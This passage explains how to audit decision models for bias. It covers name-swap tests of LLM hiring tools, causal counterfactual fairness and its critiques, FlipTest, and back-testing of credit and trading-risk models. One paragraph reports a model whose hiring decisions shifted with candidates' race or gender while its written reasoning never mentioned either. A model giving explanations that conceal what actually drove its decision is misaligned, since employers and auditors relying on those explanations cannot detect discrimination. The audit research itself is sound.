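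In Keita and colleagues' data, the conclusion depends on whether the auditor examines the job titles or the written recommendations. The first job title listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. The written recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, but mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés. When the researchers changed the name line and kept the wording fixed, only one of 16 comparisons of these adjectives showed a significant effect, and it went against the stereotype.

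*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two other tasks. Six language models summarised résumés, and four embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can compare documents, ranked résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. The researchers checked whether the summaries differed in features such as reading ease and positivity. Changing the candidate's race produced significant differences in about 17% of tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the most affected model, while changing gender had almost no effect on any model's summaries. In the rankings, race and gender had about the same effect.

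The ranking models also disagreed with each other on identical résumés. For each job, Seshadri and colleagues checked which of four groups was most common among the top-ranked tenth of résumés. With Cohere's model, White women were most common for 48% of jobs and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's, White men were most common for 73% and White women for 5%. The researchers could not explain the difference without knowing how the companies had trained the models.

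In tests of chatbots, the name may be the user's own. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines how replies in real conversations vary with the user's name. The study covered six models and 66 tasks, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and found subtle but systematic differences between groups. These differences are hard to compare with a callback gap, because advice or a story has no obvious favourable outcome to count. OpenAI acknowledges that the study dealt mainly with English text and common American names, and that many users never share their name. It still uses this kind of test, and lists a "first-person fairness" evaluation in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

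### How the auditor asks

Small changes to the instructions can double or halve a gap. Keita and colleagues also asked for a salary "based on the name only", although the model still received the whole résumé. This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral as a recruiter, the gap rose from $2,088 to $4,846, but for Llama in the same role it fell from $2,082 to $1,009. Because the instruction may itself lead a model to rely on the name, the researchers treat the result as a stress test and not as a sign of ordinary behaviour.

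The role affected pay in general more than it affected the gap. Across five models and three salary instructions, the gap was significantly smaller for the fairness-trained expert than for the recruiter in seven cases and larger in two. With the full-profile instruction, the expert's estimates were 7.2% higher than the recruiter's for Llama and 9.4% lower for Mistral. Because the expert's description also mentioned more experience and a standardised method, the results do not isolate the effect of the fairness training.

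### Adding a real employer

A simple prompt can make a model look less biased than it is in use. When Karvonen and Marks tested four open-weight models on simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

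These three models had answered only "yes" or "no". When they had to explain their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone in this last test, so the researchers replaced it with an older version. Part of the change may come simply from the stricter standard, which puts different candidates near the threshold.

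Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, which might have prompted the models to favour minority candidates. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity, the gaps stayed about the same size, and they found no other explanation. Company details do not always have such a large effect. Gao and colleagues named the employer and location in their prompts and found a racial gap of at most three points, though they tested different models and did not describe the company's culture.

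Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who read these explanations to check for discrimination could find nothing wrong.

### Random answers and fragile rankings

Some apparent bias is ordinary variation between answers. Keita and colleagues compared the top five job titles that GPT-4o-mini suggested for men and women, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of titles two lists share divided by the number of distinct titles across them. The average was 0.37, which could mean either that the model steers men and women towards different work or that its answers vary anyway. In a small check on eight other résumés, the index was 0.517 for two answers to the same prompt and 0.527 for answers for men and women, so at least for those eight,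 changing the gender made no more difference than repeating the prompt.

A system may give the same answer each time a request is repeated but a different one after a trivial edit, so repeating the request is not enough to test it. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the race or gender suggested by the name pushed an average of 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. But replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect. Adding ten typing errors or replacing line breaks with spaces also displaced résumés, though usually fewer. With Mistral's ranking model, the change in spacing alone removed 73% of the top five.

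The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. With the same model, replacing a man's name with a woman's removed 63% of those in the top five, while the reverse change removed 28%. If the ranking were simply sensitive to any small change, both swaps should have removed about the same share.

Ul Haq and colleagues found a similar problem in Laya, which, like JEV, returns decisions without writing text. Adding a line to the top of the CV removed between 12% and 24% of candidates from the shortlist, whichever group the line indicated. Even "Gender: Male" and typical White names had this effect, so the presence of an extra line seems to have mattered more than its content. Because Laya gave exactly the same scores in seven runs, these changes could be mistaken for responses to the candidate's identity.

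### Old models and newer ones

Many of these results come from models that are no longer current. Keita and colleagues published in late 2026 but used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and other older models, and they warn that newer ones may behave differently. Karvonen and Marks tested the leading models of mid-2025. These findings are still useful for designing a test but are weak evidence about a product that runs on a later model.

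Ul Haq and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found no statistically significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. The largest estimated difference in score between groups was about 0.3 points out of 100 for each model. But the same CV's score varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points for Luna and 1.4 for Sol, which makes small biases hard to detect. The test also used only one job description for each of eleven occupations and included none of the company details that made gaps between groups appear in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

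### Making a result interpretable

An auditor should use many names for each group, because testing more résumés does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of names. Suppose the effects of names within a group on the callback rate have a standard deviation of s. With k names per group, the choice of names adds 2s²/k to the variance of the measured gap. If s is one percentage point, this adds a standard error of one point with two names per group, but only 0.2 points with fifty. Seshadri and colleagues used 100 first names per group, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names.

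The auditor also needs to know how much the output changes for other reasons. Submitting the same application several times measures randomness, and replacing the name with another from the same group measures sensitivity to names in general. Making a harmless edit, such as a change in spacing, measures sensitivity to irrelevant changes. If changing race alters 12% of decisions and changing the name within a race alters 10%, the flip rate is little evidence of racial bias, though the net gap may still reveal it.

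Testing several variations of the company's own prompt shows whether the result would hold after a routine edit. The auditor should report the result for each variation separately, since an average can hide the worst case. Karvonen and Marks averaged their main results over four anti-discrimination instructions and found gaps of up to 12 points, but the gap reached 15 points for individual instructions.

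The same applies to outputs. If a company uses a model to rank candidates, summarise their résumés and suggest their pay, the auditor has to test all three, preferably on the same candidates.

When several cues change together, the auditor should also vary them separately. Testing every combination of four two-way cues takes 16 versions of each résumé. Grouping the cues into a name line and descriptive wording, as Keita and colleagues did, takes only four versions but cannot show whether a model reacted to the name, the honorific or the pronouns.

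## Counterfactual fairness tests that use a causal model

To run a causal counterfactual test, the auditor needs a theory of what the protected characteristic affects and by how much. A test that changes an applicant's race, for example, might also have to change her school and how much money she inherited. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues turned this idea into a formal criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

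### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each recorded variable about a person, that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. These causes include other recorded variables, such as race or postcode, and unrecorded background factors, such as talent or temperament, which no recorded variable affects. People usually draw the model as a graph with arrows from each cause to its effects.

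The equations in a causal model, unlike those in an ordinary regression, are supposed to hold even if someone changes one of the variables. To work out what would follow from a different race, the auditor deletes any equation that determines race, sets race to the new value, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Write A for the protected characteristic, X for the other recorded facts, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with a record of X = x and A = a,

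P(Ŷ = y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the characteristic. Both sides start from the same person's actual record. The auditor calculates the right-hand side in three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors U from the record.
2. Set A to its new value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A, and run the audited model on the new record.

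### The red car

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

Let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for other drivers, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, and let X be the driver's preference for red cars. For simplicity, suppose that X = A + U and that a driver's true risk is U. The insurer can see A and X but not U.

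For a driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5, the auditor infers that U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, sets A to 0, and recomputes the preference for red cars as 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The table compares two pricing models, one that ignores race and one that uses it.

| Predicted risk | Actual record | Only A flipped | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5X | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| X − A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two tests disagree about both models. The paired-input test passes 0.5X, which overstates the group's risk relative to other drivers by 0.5 on average, and fails X − A, which gives every driver's true risk. It errs because flipping A while leaving X at 1.5 describes a different driver. Someone outside the group with that preference for red cars would have an aggressiveness of 1.5 and would deserve a higher premium.

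Kusner and colleagues show that an insurer using ordinary linear regression could end up with either model, depending on whether it includes race. If A and U have equal variance, regression on X alone gives 0.5X plus a constant, and regression on X and A gives X − A. Leaving race out makes this insurer's predictions less fair and less accurate. Under Regulation B, an American lender in the same position could not simply add race to its model.

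An accurate model is counterfactually fair here only because race has no effect on accidents. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts arrests. Past segregation affects where people of each race live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. Suppose X now describes the neighbourhood and the arrest rate is U + 0.5X. For a person with A = 1, U = 0.5 and X = 1.5, an accurate model predicts 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Under the causal counterfactual, X falls to 0.5 and the prediction to 0.75, so the accurate model fails the test. To pass, the city would have to predict from U alone and fit the arrest records less closely. Kusner and colleagues consider that loss of accuracy reasonable, since the records partly measure where the police went.

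### When the record does not reveal the background factors

In the red-car example, the auditor can calculate U exactly, but real records are usually consistent with a range of values for U. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this by predicting first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assume that race, sex and an unobserved factor they call knowledge all affect a student's undergraduate grades, entrance exam score and first-year grades, and that race and sex do not affect knowledge.

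A student's grades and exam score could result from many levels of knowledge, some more likely than others. The researchers therefore estimated a probability distribution for the student's knowledge, drew values from it, and used them to generate new grades and scores with the student's race or sex changed. They then compared the predictions for the original and altered students.

A standard model that used every input gave different predictions when race changed. A model that left out race and sex also did, but the difference was smaller. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions, because sex hardly affected grades or exam scores in the fitted causal model. A predictor based only on inferred knowledge was fair by construction, and its typical error was about 6% larger than the standard model's.

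The paper acknowledges that this demonstration relied on assumed conditions. If race affects which schools people attend, and schools affect what people know, then knowledge is not independent of race. A predictor based on knowledge would still pass a test that wrongly assumed the two were independent.

### Allowing some causal routes and forbidding others

Full counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the characteristic, including effects that many people would accept. In the Berkeley admissions case, an auditor who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own can change the applicant's sex and leave the department unchanged. Kusner and colleagues call this version path-dependent, and other researchers call such tests path-specific. The calculation covers only the causal paths that the auditor considers unfair, and choosing those paths is a moral or legal judgement.

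In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied this approach to models that score résumés. They created 60,884 fictitious résumés for five occupations, using American population statistics so that education and experience vary with gender and race as they do in the workforce. A paired-input test removes those links by giving both candidates the same qualifications.

The researchers divided the total effect of gender or race on the score into three parts: the effect through qualifications (education and years of experience), the effect through proxies (the candidate's name and state of residence), and the remaining direct effect. A model may judge a qualification differently depending on the name, so the result can depend on whether the calculation changes qualifications or proxies first. The researchers therefore averaged the results from both orders.

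When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers from 0 to 100, the average effect of being a man rather than a woman broke down as follows:

| Route | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | +1.625 |
| Name and state | −0.778 |
| Direct | −0.881 |
| Total | −0.034 |

An auditor who compared only the totals would have found no gap. The breakdown suggests men gained about 1.6 points from their qualifications, while the other two routes together favoured women by about the same amount. If the law permits differences that come from job-related qualifications, as Yu and colleagues argue American employment law does, only the part that favours men is defensible.

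Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests that used résumés without photographs. This is unexpected, because the résumés never stated the candidate's gender. A model could infer it only from something else on the page, chiefly the first name, and the effect of names is supposed to be part of the proxy effect. They conclude that models infer gender or race and use it, which may be true. But the result may also come from their statistical method, which sorted names into broad groups, such as all those that belong to men at least 75% of the time. If a model responds to differences between names within a group, the method can count the response as direct. The split between the direct and proxy effects is therefore less reliable than the total.

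Adding a photograph to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. For construction labourers, the direct effect in the image-reading model InternVL2-8B was 0.1 points in favour of men without a photograph and 7.4 points with one. The researchers generated the faces with another AI model, so hairstyles or glasses may explain some of the change. They have not yet planted a known bias along one route to check that their method finds it there.

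### Matching people instead of modelling causes

Auditors who lack a causal model can compare each person with a similar member of the other group. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses optimal transport to choose these counterparts, which pairs members of the two groups to minimize the total difference within pairs.

Suppose three women have 1, 2 and 3 years of experience, and three men have 2, 3 and 4. The matching with the smallest total squared difference in experience pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4, for a total of 3. Matching the two identical pairs first would leave the woman with 1 year paired with the man with 4, for a total of 9. If the model accepts anyone with at least 3 years, it rejects the woman with 2 years but accepts her counterpart, while the other two women get the same decisions as their counterparts. FlipTest collects the people whose decisions differ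 from their counterparts' into a "flipset" and lists the inputs that differ most between the two groups.

Exact matching is slow for large datasets and unstable when the sample changes, so Black and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. The approximation adds some noise. When they matched a distribution with an identical copy, they found 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, whereas perfect matching with unlimited data should have produced none.

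The main test used arrest data from Chicago and a model deliberately biased by relying on age and drug arrests. The model marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, but it marked the White counterparts of 1,290 of them as low risk. Only 4 Black people were marked low risk while their White counterparts were marked high risk. The test correctly ranked drug arrests first among the changed inputs.

FlipTest can also find unfairness that cancels out in group averages. In an artificial dataset, a hiring model accepted 27% of men and 30% of women. FlipTest found 1,215 women who did better than their male counterparts and 715 who did worse. Those who did worse tended to have short hair, because the model used long hair as a proxy for being female.

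The FlipTest paper compares its method with Kusner and colleagues' causal model on the law school data. Changing Black applicants into White ones moved 811 of them into the predicted top half of the class under the causal model and 835 under FlipTest. Neither method produced any flips the other way. The two methods picked out somewhat different people, with FlipTest's flipset containing applicants with higher grades and exam scores.

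The method replaces assumptions about causes with an assumption about similarity. In the law school test, the researchers measured grades and exam scores in their original units, so a five-point difference on the exam counted for more than any possible difference in grade-point average, which runs from 0 to about 4. Rescaling the inputs could have produced different counterparts and flips.

FlipTest's matching also preserves every difference between the groups, whether or not that difference is a fair basis for the decision. In another artificial example, one group had more previous arrests, and the model used only arrests to decide. FlipTest found 2,572 flips in one direction and none in the other. If arrests are a fair basis for the decision, these flips are not evidence of discrimination. Black and colleagues therefore treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further.

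### Scoring each live prediction

Both earlier approaches need altered records or matched groups. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) proposes a score that a company can calculate for every decision as its model makes it. The score uses gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when one input changes slightly.

The company trains a second model to predict a person's protected characteristic from the same inputs. For each input, it multiplies the size of the audited model's gradient by the size of the second model's gradient, and then adds up the results:

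sensitivity = Σ |gradient of the characteristic model| × |gradient of the audited model|

A high score means that the audited model depends heavily on inputs that reveal the characteristic. The company can send such cases to a person for review. It needs to know people's race or sex to train the second model, but not to score a new case. The test also requires access to the internals of both models, which outside auditors seldom have.

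The red car example shows how the score can mislead. Suppose the second model has a gradient of 0.6 for the preference for red cars and 0.4 for the race field. The unfair predictor 0.5X then scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the fair predictor X − A scores 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0. The fair predictor scores higher because the formula ignores plus and minus signs, so it does not account for the two inputs cancelling out.

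Maughan and colleagues accept that their score can raise false alarms, but they say it will not miss real violations as long as the second model captures the inputs' correlations with the characteristic. That condition can easily fail when the race field is one of the inputs. The second model can then predict race perfectly from that field without using red cars as a predictor, which would give 0.5X a score of zero.

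In experiments on census income data and the COMPAS records, unfair predictions tended to score higher than fair ones. If one unfair and one fair prediction were picked at random, the unfair one would have the higher score between 57% and 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure varied with the dataset, the characteristic and the amount of training.

Even those figures depend on a doubtful standard of unfairness. The researchers had no real counterfactuals, so they trained a comparison model on the original records plus copies with race or sex flipped, and treated any disagreement with that model as a sign of unfairness. The copies left proxies such as occupation unchanged, so the comparison model may itself have been unfair, as Maughan and colleagues point out. In that case, some of the score's apparent mistakes were correct.

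### What the data cannot settle

A causal graph can conflict with the data, but one that fits the data may still be wrong. Suppose red cars are popular with people of every race in one region, and more members of the group live there because their ancestors settled there. Ancestry now affects both the driver's race and the preference for red cars. Changing this driver's race would leave the preference at 1.5, so 0.5X would pass the causal test and X − A would fail it. The insurer's records of race and car preference could still be the same as before.

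Statisticians call this hidden confounding. An auditor who cannot rule it out can run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the test under a range of assumptions. In this example, the groups' average preference for red cars differs by 1. The table shows how the prediction for our driver changes if race causes all, some or none of that difference.

| Share of the difference caused by race | Change in 0.5X | Change in X − A |
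|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0% | 0 | +1 |

An auditor who tolerates a change of up to 0.2 would pass 0.5X only if race causes at most 40% of the difference, and X − A only if race causes at least 80%. If other evidence puts the share between 60% and 100%, the change in 0.5X is between −0.5 and −0.3, so that model fails whatever the exact share is. The change in X − A is between 0 and 0.4, so the test is inconclusive for that model. An auditor with several plausible causal models can do the same with each of them. Kusner and colleagues mention a later method for training a predictor to be approximately fair under all of them at once.

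Hidden factors can also connect the other variables. For example, a coaching course might raise both a student's grades and exam score. If the auditor leaves this link out of the causal model, the inferred background factors may no longer be independent of race. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) reports that Kilbertus and colleagues examined in 2020 how such links affect counterfactual fairness.

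The way people enter a dataset can cause similar trouble. The law school survey includes only admitted students. Suppose knowledge has the same bell-shaped distribution among White and Black applicants, but schools admit White applicants with above-average knowledge and Black applicants only if they are at least one standard deviation above average. Admitted White students would then average about 0.8 standard deviations above the applicant average, and admitted Black students about 1.5. An auditor who assumes that the two groups of students are equally knowledgeable will misjudge how race affects their exam scores. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic emphasised this kind of selection in a 2022 paper on causal fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, agrees that it is important, although he co-wrote the 2017 paper and disputes other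 parts of their criticism.

An experiment can show how changing something affects people on average, but not how one person would have fared under each condition, because nobody experiences both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and that the untestable parts of a causal model are conjectures.

### Can race change while the person stays the same?

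Some critics doubt that the counterfactual makes sense. If a Black loan applicant had been White from birth, she would probably have had different parents, schools, neighbours and friends, and it is hard to say which background factors would have stayed the same. If only the lender's perception of her race had been different, most of her life would be unchanged, but the test would then leave out most of how race has affected her life.

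Legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and philosopher Lily Hu take this objection further, arguing that much of what a causal graph shows as an effect of race or sex is part of what it means to belong to that group in a particular society. On this view, an auditor who removes those supposed effects is no longer studying the same category. Kasirzadeh and Smart reached a related conclusion in 2021, which Rosenblatt and Witter summarise as the claim that counterfactual fairness may need an "incoherent theory" of social categories, some of which may not allow counterfactual changes.

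Kusner and colleagues answer that changing a person's race is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For instance, randomly assigning names to job applications changes the race that employers perceive. The researchers also consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, since a complaint of unfair treatment usually depends on a causal chain from one of them to the outcome. Silva adds that particular aspects of race can have effects even though one overall change is hard to define.

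This reply is convincing for the particular aspects, because an auditor can reasonably estimate how a lender's model would respond to a different name, or to the income the applicant would have had without discrimination at work. The reply is less convincing for a single figure meant to represent the applicant "as a White woman". Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty by stating exactly which changes the test makes, which turns the audit into a set of path-specific tests.

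### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that using a causal model adds very little, because counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity. An auditor can check demographic parity by comparing the predictions for each group.

Half of their argument holds in the simplest case, where a prediction depends only on background factors that have the same distribution in every group. The predictions must then also have the same distribution in every group. Silva accepts this, but notes that it does not extend to path-specific tests or to every causal graph. Where it does apply, an auditor can use demographic parity as an easy preliminary check, because a model that violates it cannot be counterfactually fair.

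The other half of the argument is that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. The proof treats the prediction as the person's background factor. Since the prediction has the same distribution in each group, it is independent of race, and a new predictor that repeats it will not change when race does. Silva objects that calling the prediction a background factor does not make it one of the causes of a person's record.

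A simplified version of his counterexample makes the gap clear. Suppose that a university scores applicants by how far they are above or below their own group's average, measured in standard deviations. If the original marks follow a bell curve in both groups, the scores have the same distribution in each, so demographic parity holds. Take an applicant who scores 1. Her score as a member of the other group depends on how closely people's marks in the two situations are correlated. With a correlation of 1, she would still score 1. With a correlation of 0.5, her expected score would be 0.5, and if the university admits everyone above 0.5, she would have only an even chance of a place. No dataset can reveal the correlation, because nobody's marks exist for both groups. (When FlipTest matches people on a single input, it keeps their rank within the group, which amounts to assuming a correlation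 of 1.)

Rosenblatt and Witter say they are free to choose their causal model. Their theorem is therefore of little use for an audit, because an auditor with the same freedom could approve any predictive model that satisfies demographic parity. Their experiment on the law school data also counts against treating counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as equivalent. Rescaling predictions within each group and using inferred knowledge both achieved approximate demographic parity, and rescaling was slightly more accurate. But the two methods ranked individual Black men very differently, so the choice of method would still matter a great deal to applicants.

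### Can enforcing it leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raised a different objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). They argue that when a policy satisfies a causal definition of fairness, there is almost always another policy that violates the definition and that everyone whose aims fall within a broad, reasonable range would prefer.

An invented law school with 200 places and 400 applicants shows how this can happen. Half the applicants are from a group that faces discrimination. Half the applicants in each group are resilient, meaning they would do equally well in either group. The others would do very well without discrimination but badly with it. The table gives the applicants' chances of graduating.

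| | Without discrimination | With discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient students | 80% | 80% |
| Other students | 90% | 60% |

To be counterfactually fair, the school must give each student the same chance of admission they would have had in the other group. Its best policy under this constraint is to admit all 200 resilient students, of whom 160 will graduate. It could instead admit the resilient students from the group that faces discrimination and the other students from the group that does not. Each group would still get 100 places, and 80 + 90 = 170 students would graduate. Anyone who cares only about graduation and diversity would prefer the second policy.

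"Everyone" here means the people who judge the policy by its totals, not the 100 resilient students who would lose their places because they belong to the group that does not face discrimination. Whether ten more graduates justify this is a moral question.

Silva points out that counterfactual fairness constrains a prediction, while an institution can consider other factors when it decides. For example, a lender could use an ordinary risk model to screen out extreme cases and rank the remaining applicants with a counterfactually fair one. He also discusses an objection he considers more fundamental. If customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, a fair prediction will not bring them back, and the owner may get a loan the business cannot repay.

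He proposes that society share the cost of such failures, through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. Kusner and colleagues hope that fair lending would also lead to more successful businesses owned by women, which would gradually weaken the prejudice against them. Neither paper tests these proposals, and a bank that adopted the criterion on its own would leave the borrower with much of the risk.

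## Comparing past predictions with what happened

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but nobody can observe how she would have fared as a member of another group. A back-test relies on observed outcomes like repayment, so it needs no causal model. The auditor still has to decide which predictions to test, what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it.

### Building the test

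Suppose an auditor back-tests the lender's car-loan model on loans from 2024. The auditor takes the score the software logged at each decision, with its date and the model version. If the lender switched versions in July, the auditor should test each version separately. If the software scored some applicants more than once, the auditor needs a rule for choosing which score to use, such as the one behind the final decision.

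The back-test should measure the same outcome the model predicts. Here that outcome is falling ninety days behind on payments within a year of the loan, so the last results arrive at the end of 2025. If the model predicted default over two years, a one-year test would make its predicted default rates look too high.

The auditor matches predictions to outcomes by loan number and counts the loans without a match. If the lender sold its worst loans to a debt collector and deleted the records, the remaining loans will show a lower default rate than the full set. The test also excludes refused applicants, because they have no loan to repay.

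The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the auditor has to check calibration separately.

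The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, so lower is better. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 12%, the squared difference is 0.0144 if she repays and 0.7744 if she defaults.

Error rates depend on both the model and the threshold for flagging a case. Sensitivity is the share of bad outcomes that the model flagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turned out badly.

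The auditor should check calibration for each band of predicted risk within each group. In this invented example, two groups have 1,000 loans each.

| | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, predicted risk 4% | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Group A, predicted risk 12% | 500 | 60 | 60 |
| Group B, predicted risk 4% | 500 | 20 | 40 |
| Group B, predicted risk 12% | 500 | 60 | 40 |
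| Total | 2,000 | 160 | 160 |

The predicted number of defaults is exactly right, both overall and for each group. But in group B, 8% of borrowers in each band defaulted, so the score did not separate higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones. If the lender charged more for higher predicted risk, half of group B paid too much.

The auditor should set the pass mark before seeing the results, for example that actual defaults must be within 20% of predicted defaults in every group. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance likewise refers to performance thresholds that a bank has already established. Running a simpler model on the same loans also helps. The simplest assigns every borrower the average risk. If 12% of borrowers default, that model has a Brier score of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, so a complicated model that scores 0.104 improves on it very little.

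### Logged predictions and replay

An auditor can replay past cases by running the model now on stored inputs instead of using logged predictions. Replay is the only way to test a new version on old cases. But it can produce predictions that nobody could have made at the time, because the stored inputs may include later corrections and additions.

Suppose a borrower missed a credit-card payment in March and applied for a car loan on 1 April. The card company had not yet reported the missed payment, so the model received a clean record and predicted a 12% risk of default. The company reported it on 20 April, and the credit agency entered it under its March date. An auditor who replays the case a year later, using every payment record dated before 1 April, includes the missed payment and gets 20%. If the borrower defaulted, the replay makes the model look more accurate than it was.

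Selecting records by event date can still let in information the model did not have at the time. The auditor needs either the date each item became available to the model or a saved copy of the original inputs. A useful first check is to run the old version of the model on the saved inputs, which should reproduce the logged score.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested their model for predicting which inpatients at a hospital would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored 26,864 hospital stays daily, and the researchers stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. They compared these live scores with the scores it produced when run on the previous year's records from the hospital's research database.

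The AUROC was 0.778 in the replay and 0.767 live, well within the margin of error. The Brier score worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. To find out why, the researchers extracted the live year's records again from the research database and replayed the model on them. They could then measure the effect of time by comparing the two replayed years, and the effect of the data source by comparing the live scores with the replay for the same year. Most of the gap came from the data source, even though the pandemic had disrupted hospital care. Staff sometimes backdate vital signs, for example, so a replay can include readings that were not yet in the system when the live model ran.

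### The 250-day test for trading losses

Bank regulators made back-testing a formal rule in the 1990s. Each day, a bank with a trading business estimates its value-at-risk, which at the 99% level is the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, that day is an exception. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, has banks count exceptions over the last 250 trading days, a period in which an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions.

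The framework sorts the results into three zones. The table shows how often models of different quality would fall in each zone, calculated from the Committee's probabilities.

| Exceptions | Zone | Accurate model (99%) | Model that covers 98% of days | Model that covers 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

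A model that covers 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones. The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark. It treated a result in the middle zone as a reason to ask questions, and the bank had to show that its model was sound.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, keeps the same boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. To find the capital they must hold, banks multiply their risk estimate by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2 in the red zone. A day counts as an exception if its profit figure or risk estimate is missing, so a bank can't lower its count by losing records. Auditors of other models could use the same rule when they match predictions with outcomes.

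The model estimates the loss on the positions a bank holds in the evening, but traders change those positions the next day. The current rules therefore require banks to count exceptions both for the actual result and for the result without that trading, and to use the higher count. Banks must also test each trading desk separately, because one desk's failures may not show up in the bank's total. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, can no longer use its own model to set capital.

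### Counting exceptions and checking for clusters

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a statistical test of the number of exceptions. If x exceptions occur in n days and the model predicts a rate of p, the statistic is:

2 × [x ln(x / np) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (n(1 − p)))]

A model fails if the statistic exceeds 3.84, which should happen to an accurate model about one time in twenty. Seven exceptions in 250 days give 5.5, so the model fails, while six give 3.6, so it passes. Having no exceptions gives 5.0, which also fails, because a bank whose losses never exceed its estimate may be overstating its risk. The 3.84 limit is only approximate with so few exceptions. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so it actually fails nearly one time in ten.

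Kupiec's test does not account for the order of the exceptions. Four in a row suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent, even though four spread over a year would be unremarkable. Peter Christoffersen's test, also from 1995, compares the rate of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the rate on other days. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* lists this approach, under the name "interval forecast", among three available to regulators.

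If the four exceptions fall on consecutive days, three of the four days that follow an exception are also exceptions, compared with one of the other 245 days. Christoffersen's statistic is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods (logarithms of the probability of the observed sequence). One is calculated with separate exception rates for days that follow an exception and days that don't, and the other with a single rate. For this sequence the statistic is 23.5, far above the same limit of 3.84. If the four exceptions are well apart, it is about 0.1, but the model is in the green zone in both cases.

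### When borrowers default together

Loans have a similar problem, because a recession or a factory closure can make many borrowers default at once. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for each of 1,000 loans, and 65 borrowers default instead of the expected 50. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9

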